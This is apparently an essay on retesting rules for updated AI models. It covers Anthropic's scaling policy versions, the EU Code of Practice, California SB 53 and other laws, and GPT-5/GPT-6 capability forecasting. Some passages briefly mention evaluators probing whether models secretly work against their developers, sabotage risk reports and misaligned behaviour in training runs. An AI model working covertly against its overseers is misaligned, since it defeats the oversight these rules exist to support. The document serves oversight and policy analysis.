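The first version of the policy defined "scaling" as any increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more training compute or from better algorithms. It set a three-month interval between rounds of tests. It apparently also required tests after each fourfold increase in *effective compute*, since Anthropic's later list of changes includes a new interval in 2024 but no change to the multiple. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given score, using it with the same amount of compute doubles the effective compute.

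In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams wanted more time to bring out what the models could do. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk.

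Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, which could look like relaxing a rule because it had broken it. Anthropic said the three-month deadline made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The missing techniques partly support this, since a rushed test that omits step-by-step reasoning can badly underestimate a model, as it would have with GPT-4 on the happy-number test. But a three-day delay doesn't show that the interval had to double, since a four-month deadline would also have covered it.

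### "Notably more capable"

Version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), divided the testing into two stages. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment on new and existing models, as needed, to see whether each was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if either of these was true:

- its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them;
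- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

A comprehensive assessment took much more work. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and test for the abilities each would require. It had to run these tests on versions without safety training, using the tools and expert prompting a realistic attacker might have. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. It aimed to finish within about a month.

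Anthropic used a six-month calendar interval because it had no better measure of what fine-tuning, tools and prompting add. A footnote links to the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, whose compute-equivalent gains were too rough to base a rule on. Under a calendar interval, six months with one small update count the same as six months with a dozen large ones.

Still, the rule had two advantages for tracking small updates. Its testing schedule applied to models already in use, so a model that gained a browser and better prompts would come up for testing even if its name and weights never changed. The preliminary stage also let Anthropic find out with less work whether it needed to run the more demanding tests.

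The fourfold standard was fairly high, however, and even the October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't trigger a full evaluation. Under version 2.2, if a model was only just below a risk threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit its further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

### Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0, which dropped the fourfold standard and the preliminary assessment. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It describes their test results and safeguards, and gives Anthropic's view of the remaining risk.

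Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. Between reports, it must publish an "off-cycle" analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

What Anthropic must do after a bad result has also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. Under version 3, it must explain the risk and whether the benefits justify it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

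Anthropic replies that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures.

In July 2026, Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) so that each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to write thorough reports that stay useful for several months, without having to add very recent changes at short notice.

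That November, the Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) stated that Anthropic had activated part of the policy before its stock market flotation. The report relied on the headline and introduction of a Financial Times article, so it is weak evidence about which rule Anthropic had applied.

### Why the baseline matters

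Suppose Anthropic releases a series of updates, each increasing effective compute 1.5-fold. None would ever reach the fourfold threshold if Anthropic compared each update only with the one before. But the first four have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, so the fourth requires a comprehensive assessment if that model is the baseline. If the updates came every two months, the six-month rule would require an assessment sooner, at the third.

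Anthropic has changed its baseline since then:

| Version | What calls for a new assessment or analysis | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of enhancements | The last model to have had a comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A new public model that is significantly more capable | The models in the most recent Risk Report |
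| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

Under version 3.0, the baseline stayed fixed between Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, the public analysis that serves as the baseline can be "in a prior Risk Report, System Card, or other public artifact". If Anthropic publishes a system card covering these risks with every update, the baseline moves each time, and no step in a long series of 1.5-fold steps might ever count as significant.

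This is less serious than it looks, because each update in that series would need its own published analysis to move the baseline, and the next regular Risk Report would cover all of them. But the policy sets no minimum standard for the analysis, so a few paragraphs in a system card can move the baseline as far as a full Risk Report can. Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards. The rule would be stronger if only a full assessment could move the baseline, as in version 2.2.

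Anthropic has used a completely fixed baseline to decide which models need a report on the risk of sabotage. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Eventually, however, every new model exceeds a fixed baseline, and the rule no longer helps to decide which ones need the most attention.

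Google DeepMind also combined a compute step with a time limit. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the example above, the sixfold step would require tests at the fifth update instead of the fourth, unless the three-month limit came first.

### How much can change between reports

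A time limit allows however much progress happens within it. If time horizons double every *d* months, an interval of *T* months allows them to grow by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months or so, but recent estimates are closer to four. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's models improve at these rates, its choice of interval has the following effect:

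| Interval | Gain on the Epoch index | Growth in time horizon, doubling every seven months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.75 points | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months | 7.5 points | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Seven months | 8.75 points | 2 times | 3.4 times |

Over the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024, a model's time horizon would grow 1.8 times at the older rate and 2.8 times at the recent one. Limiting growth to 1.8 times again would require testing about every three and a half months, an interval not much longer than the one Anthropic gave up. The current policy permits an interval that short, but the company published its Risk Reports in February and August 2026, at the slow end of the policy's range.

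The seven-month row shows the effect of the coverage date. A model that Anthropic releases just after one report's coverage date is not covered until the next report. The first report may come out 30 days after its coverage date, and the next may come out six months after that, so the model could be in use for up to about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. It might have a system card in the meantime. A large advance would require an off-cycle analysis, so the longest waits should apply only to models that Anthropic considers modest improvements.

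Unlike a calendar, a compute trigger also adapts to the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of AI progress doubling in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the usual ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes about 3.8 months instead of 7.6, and the increase after six months is ninefold. Version 2.2's compute trigger would have required an earlier test as progress sped up, whereas version 3.4 relies on someone at Anthropic noticing that a model is significantly more capable.

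Anthropic had reasons to distrust effective compute as a measure. It called the concept "fairly new" and its measurement an open research question. The measure also described pre-trained models, while much of the recent progress has come from later training and tools. Anthropic could still use a rough number as a backstop by keeping its judgement-based rule and also requiring an analysis whenever a fixed set of automated tests improved by a stated amount.

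### Safety margins

Models can improve between tests, so evaluators need to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and the danger threshold. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain to cover better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. That seems thin, since most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to a more than fivefold increase in compute on the tasks they helped with. But a good test would already include the obvious enhancements, so the margin would only have to cover new ones.

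Anthropic had trouble applying this rule. In its October 2024 review, it acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area of risk to establish the buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in its 2024 policy, which called for informal forecasts of how further training and research would affect the results.

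Version 2.2 still included "headroom" for improvements that might be made to a model after testing, either by customers using Anthropic's fine-tuning products or by thieves in the months after stealing it. Anthropic considered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, which excluded those that need confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

METR wanted to base the margin on measured gains, such as the 26 points from OpenAI's post-training and the 8 from METR's own harness in its GPT-4 experiment. Using those figures, an evaluator who expects only outsiders to tinker with the model before the next test might treat a score of 30% as 38%. One who expects the developer to keep training the model should allow for much more. Both figures are too uncertain to serve as a standard margin.

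The longer a company waits between tests, the more margin it needs. Suppose, for example, that a company wants stronger safeguards in place before a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. If it tests every six months and time horizons double every four months, the horizon could grow 2.8-fold between tests. METR's estimates can also be off by a factor of about two. The company should therefore add the safeguards when the measured horizon reaches 40/(2.8 × 2), or about 7 hours. If its measurement is accurate and the trend continues, it will have them about ten months before it needs them.

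During those ten months, safeguards inconvenience customers and delay products. If the company tested every three months, it could wait to apply them until the measured horizon reached about 12 hours, seven months before the threshold. Testing more often would let it use a smaller margin, if the extra tests were reliable. This gives the company a commercial reason to test frequently, which it can weigh against the cost of the tests.

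All these calculations assume that capability grows steadily. In 2024 Anthropic considered its missing buffer a minimal risk partly because improvements were fairly smooth. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", and a margin based on past trends offers little protection against a sudden change.

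### Reports that a company writes about itself

Anthropic's own staff decide whether a model is significantly more capable and write the Risk Reports, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve. As internal checks, the policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the full text and lets staff report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right.

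Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report's substance only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research) and omits from its public version information that readers would need to judge the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review.

Anthropic has gone beyond these requirements by inviting reviews of its reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low for Opus 4.6, but if the reasoning is weak, it will be a poor guide to the next model.

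The August report is some evidence that Anthropic will publish bad news about itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model it did not plan to release. It also said that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

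The filters were still off when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. The fault was in the safeguards around the models, so finding it required checking whether the filters were running, and better capability tests wouldn't have helped.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) withdrew his earlier scepticism about the company's risk reports because Anthropic had revealed so much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His judgement assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst, a reservation that applies to any report of this kind.

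### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this arrangement. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, which could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and uses its models internally. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it evaluates models and has since become an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits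 what happened at Hugging Face.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text.

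The agreements that followed vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access that Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
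| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to its checkpoints | Not specified in OpenAI's description of the work |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

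Anthropic announced the METR arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But if Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing what was removed.

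Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, was more controversial. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a reasonable minimum, because a firm with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to soften its findings.

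OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with Transluce as the fourth evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the project, which is much less than an employee's access. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

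Embedded evaluators could make up for some weaknesses in the triggers. With access to internal test results, METR could check before the next Risk Report whether Anthropic was right to treat an update as minor. But the announced terms don't require METR to check each update. OpenAI's first projects focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and may never measure how much a public update adds to ChatGPT.

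These arrangements are also voluntary, so the companies can end them. On 30 November Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also wants developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally. Such a rule would need to define "new" so that it covers updates to old models.

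## When the law requires a new assessment of an updated model

Anthropic could rewrite its rules on retesting because they were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. Neither law states how much a model may improve before its developer must assess it again, which leaves much of that judgement to the developer.

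### Which versions count as one model in Europe

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

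The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when an update counts as a new model. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and considers whatever the provider later builds from that run, before or after release, to be the same model.

A model's name does not affect whether the law treats it as new. OpenAI's six updates to GPT-4o would count as one model if they all came from the same pre-training run. A developer could also train an old model further and release it under a new major version number without creating a new model in law. A replacement pre-trained from scratch would be a new model even if it kept the old name.

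Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the Commission's draft allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model. The final version prevents a provider from escaping its duties towards an old model by calling an update a new product. The provider must keep the documentation current and continue to assess the model's risks.

The drawback is that even a very large update doesn't trigger the duties that apply when a provider first puts a model on the EU market. The provider still has a continuing duty to assess risks, but the European Commission describes that duty loosely. The Commission suggests more thorough work "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but doesn't say how long the intervals should be.

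Later training counts towards the compute threshold. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later updates add 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if each update was small. According to Orrick, compute estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so it may be unclear exactly when a model crosses the threshold.

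### When another company modifies the model

Different rules apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the company would need to document only its own changes and the new training data.

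The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the minimum as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Orrick points out that the Commission treats the test as an indication rather than a strict rule.

The test is a poor guide to capability. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, yet most enhancements improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Adding a browser takes no training compute, so it could never meet the test. But a high threshold spares the many companies that adapt existing models from duties meant for the original developers, as the Commission intended.

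Cursor may be a borderline case because it made Composer 2 by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. If its training used more than a third as much compute as Moonshot's, Cursor would probably count as a provider. If it used less, releasing a new checkpoint every five hours wouldn't make it a provider under this test.

### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

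Signatories must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company chooses what triggers them, which can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in users' access or in the model's thinking budget or tools. The company must justify its choices in a safety framework that it shares with the EU's AI Office. If the results are worrying, it may need to test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment.

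In a full assessment, the company:

1. identifies the severe risks that the model could create;
2. analyses each one, using evaluations and other evidence;
3. decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for later improvements and weak tests;
4. if they aren't, strengthens the safeguards and starts again.

The company presents the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

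After a model's release, the Code requires another full assessment and an updated report if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasoning. One example is a material change in capability from further post-training, additional tools or more computation for each answer. Serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also be grounds. If the company makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must finish the assessment before it releases the change.

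The Code requires a company to consider whether the reasoning in its last report still holds, so ten small updates could together require an assessment that none would require alone. This handles a series of small updates better than comparing each version only with the one before. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, a brief public analysis can reset the baseline. The Code's weak point is that it doesn't define "materially".

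There is also a time limit. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Since the Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as the same model, a decimal release shouldn't restart the clock unless it comes with an updated report. The company can skip the six-month update if:

- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report;
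- it will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Under the third exemption, companies don't have to repeat work on models that add little risk. A reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

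To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause a disaster, and know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the company can also skip outside evaluation and does not have to publish a summary report.

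Some older models can serve as references without having had a full assessment under the Code. When the Code came out, the experts who led its drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with these duties. All three were already on the market, so they could serve as references if they met the other conditions. The exemption would be most useful for smaller or cheaper models, since a clearly stronger successor would score too high to qualify.

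A company may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so the baseline can still drift if each new model becomes the reference for the next. Each new reference model would need its own full assessment, but the Code allows companies to reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Comparing every new model with the same reference model would prevent the drift.

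Small benchmarks make the problem worse because they can miss a real improvement. AISI, for example, made ten attempts with each checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which could have been too few to detect one. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for such measurement errors but doesn't specify how wide.

### How far tools and the harness count

The Code applies to models rather than whole systems, but companies can't comply by testing a model without its tools. The Code treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model. When evaluators test for a risk, they must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in that way. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools and an equivalent harness. Expected use includes products that the company is planning or considering, and products it knows people already build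 with similar models.

By this standard, a safety evaluator couldn't rely only on GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because customers can use the memory features that raised it to 99.9%. A company that sells a product containing its own model must also monitor how the model behaves in that product.

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of thorough testing is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. In those four weeks, a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release about 134 checkpoints. It couldn't fully assess each one before release, so it would need good evidence that most of them made no material change.

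### What California means by "substantially modified"

California's law emphasizes publication more. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so updates can turn a model just below the threshold into a frontier model.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

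SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one of them have to report it. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have even less guidance on what the term means.

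A large developer can't quietly loosen its definition of a substantial modification, because it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The law doesn't require the department to consider what counts as a substantial modification.

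Even when SB 53 requires a report on an update, it doesn't clearly require a new assessment. In the report, the developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework lets the developer rely on an earlier assessment, it can presumably do so and explain this in the report.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The law sets a schedule for reporting assessments but doesn't clearly require a new assessment each quarter.

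### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its terms on new and substantially modified models closely follow California's, so it leaves much the same question open.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's SB 53 leaves out the annual third-party audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, had included. An annual audit comes due even if a developer considers all its updates minor. But auditors who check only whether a company followed its procedures may learn little about what an updated model can do. A year is also a long gap, since time horizons that double every four months would grow eightfold between audits.

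### Three changes under each rule

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and has a model above both the European and Californian thresholds. It could add a browser without changing the weights, release a new checkpoint under the old name, or release a new generation. The rules apply as follows:

| Question | Browser added to an unchanged model | New checkpoint under an old name | New generation |
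|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a new model under the EU guidelines? | No | No, if it comes from the same pre-training run | Yes, if it comes from a new pre-training run |
| Does the EU Code require a full assessment before release? | Yes, if it materially undermines the reasoning in the last report. Open: what is material | The same, with the same question open | Yes for a new model; otherwise the same as for a checkpoint |
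| Does California require a transparency report? | Open: whether a tool modifies the model at all, and whether the change is substantial | Open: depends on the developer's own criteria | Yes |
| Will New York require one from 2027? | Open, as in California | Open, as in California | Yes |
| Will Illinois' annual audits from 2028 examine the change? | Open: depends on what the auditors test | Open, for the same reason | Open, for the same reason |

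Adding a browser is the hardest case in California. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could be broad enough to include the model's tools. But its examples of modifications that count towards training compute are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could argue that adding a browser doesn't modify the model. That argument would be harder to make under the EU Code, which explicitly mentions additional tools.

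The gap matters because tools can greatly change what a model can do, as plugins did for GPT-4 on GAIA. A company might voluntarily publish a system card for a product with new tools, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, but California's wording doesn't clearly require one.

The October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how the second column might work in practice. Anthropic released it before either law's duties applied, and its training compute isn't public, so the example is hypothetical. Anthropic found that the model had become more capable in every area it tested for catastrophic risk. Under the Code, Anthropic would have had to consider whether these gains undermined its earlier reasoning, even though they were too small to trigger a full evaluation under its own policy. In California, whether the upgrade needed a new assessment would have depended on the criteria in Anthropic's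 framework.

Under European law, whether a new generation counts as an update depends on how the developer made the model. One built from an old pre-training run would be an update, but if it were materially more capable, it would probably still need a full assessment before release. California's law is simpler to apply, because a new generation would almost certainly count as either a new model or a substantially modified one.

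### The dispute over six-month reports

While the EU was drafting the Code, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to fixed six-month reporting. It argues that regular reports on whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and whether the frameworks are adequate, "are not risk-based", and warns that they would divert safety staff to "redundant documentation". It proposes that companies instead update their Model Reports when there are major shifts in a model's risk profile.

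The final Code partly addresses this objection. Companies must review their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them. The six-month limit applies to Model Reports for the most capable models, except those that are unchanged or similarly safe.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. The company said its three-month deadline led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. Two 20-day rounds of evaluation would also take up 40 of the roughly 250 working days in a year, although a company could reduce this by running tests in parallel and reusing earlier results.

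But a company can't respond to a major shift in risk unless it notices the shift, which usually requires testing. A fixed deadline makes the company test even when it believes nothing important has changed. Risks can also increase without any action by the developer. For instance, Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. A similar advance by outsiders in a dangerous field could make an old assessment too optimistic.

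Deadlines are also easier to enforce. The AI Office can see whether a report has arrived, but it may not know that a company has missed a material change. The Code also requires assessments after material changes, which addresses the risk under a deadline alone that a dangerous update could come the day after a report. Its exemption for unchanged models removes much of the redundant work.

The industry paper also argued that the Code should cover only practices "at the model layer", leaving whole systems to other parts of the AI Act. Tests of the bare model alone would miss much of what a browser or a better harness adds, though a developer can't test every product its customers might build. The final Code is a compromise that requires evaluators to consider only the tools and harnesses that the company knows about or can reasonably foresee.

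### Who can challenge a developer's judgement

During the first year of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the AI Office promised to work with signatories who hadn't yet fully implemented the Code, rather than treat them as having broken it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions as the same model, so under a literal reading, recent updates to those older models might also have the 2027 deadline.

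The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company could therefore argue in court that the Commission has misread what counts as one model. Disputes about individual updates may be harder for the public to follow, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and signatories must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

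California requires developers to publish both their criteria for a substantial modification and their transparency reports, so outsiders have more to examine. Anyone can compare an update with those criteria, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 53 provides for civil penalties and prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. However, a company that defines substantial modification very narrowly could follow its definition honestly and still publish nothing about an important update.

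## From GPT-4 to GPT-6: forecasting when progress comes in small steps

Forecasting questions have the same weakness as laws on updated models, because someone must define in advance what counts. Many forecasters chose the simplest definition and asked when OpenAI would release a model called GPT-5, and later GPT-6. Those release dates are fairly easy to check, but they turned out to be a poor guide to how fast the models were improving.

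### GPT-5 and the records before it

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 24.2 points. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its o3-pro model already held the record at 148.0. The record had risen since GPT-4 in about a dozen steps averaging about 2 points each, so GPT-5's 2.0-point step was typical.

Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index score into an expected score on each benchmark, which makes these differences easier to picture. On a hypothetical benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 where GPT-4 would score 50%, the index formula gives o3-pro 90% and GPT-5 92%. GPT-5 would have seemed a huge improvement to someone coming straight from GPT-4, but barely an improvement to someone already using o3-pro.

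This largely explains why GPT-5 disappointed people. Heavy users and reviewers had probably tried o3 or o3-pro and were comparing GPT-5 with those. People who had only used GPT-4o had more reason to be impressed, since its November 2024 version scores 129.25. But Epoch AI tested GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort, while ChatGPT's router sent many questions to a faster model.

GPT-4's long lead had also set an unusual standard. According to Epoch AI, the model led the index for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year…* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Even a very good new model could not easily lead for a year against so many competitors.

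OpenAI's progress continued at much the same rate under the GPT-5 name:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | +2.4 |
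| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | +2.7 |

GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Four weeks later GPT-5.2, another 0.1 step in version number, brought the largest gain in the table. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 11.3 points higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5 is a standard model and the Pro version is more expensive. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.

A later page from Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, a gain of about 5 points in a little over four months. That is about 14 points a year (between 11 and 16, allowing for rounding), compared with about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. On this index, the pace of progress did not visibly change when the version number went from 5 to 6.

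A forecaster could have done well by ignoring model names. A straight line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises 15 points a year gives 160.6 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and 166.1 on the day it launched Astra, both within a point of the actual scores. Epoch AI estimated that rate from data up to December 2025, which was after GPT-5 came out, but the estimate was available before most of the releases in the table.

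### Questions about GPT-5 and GPT-6

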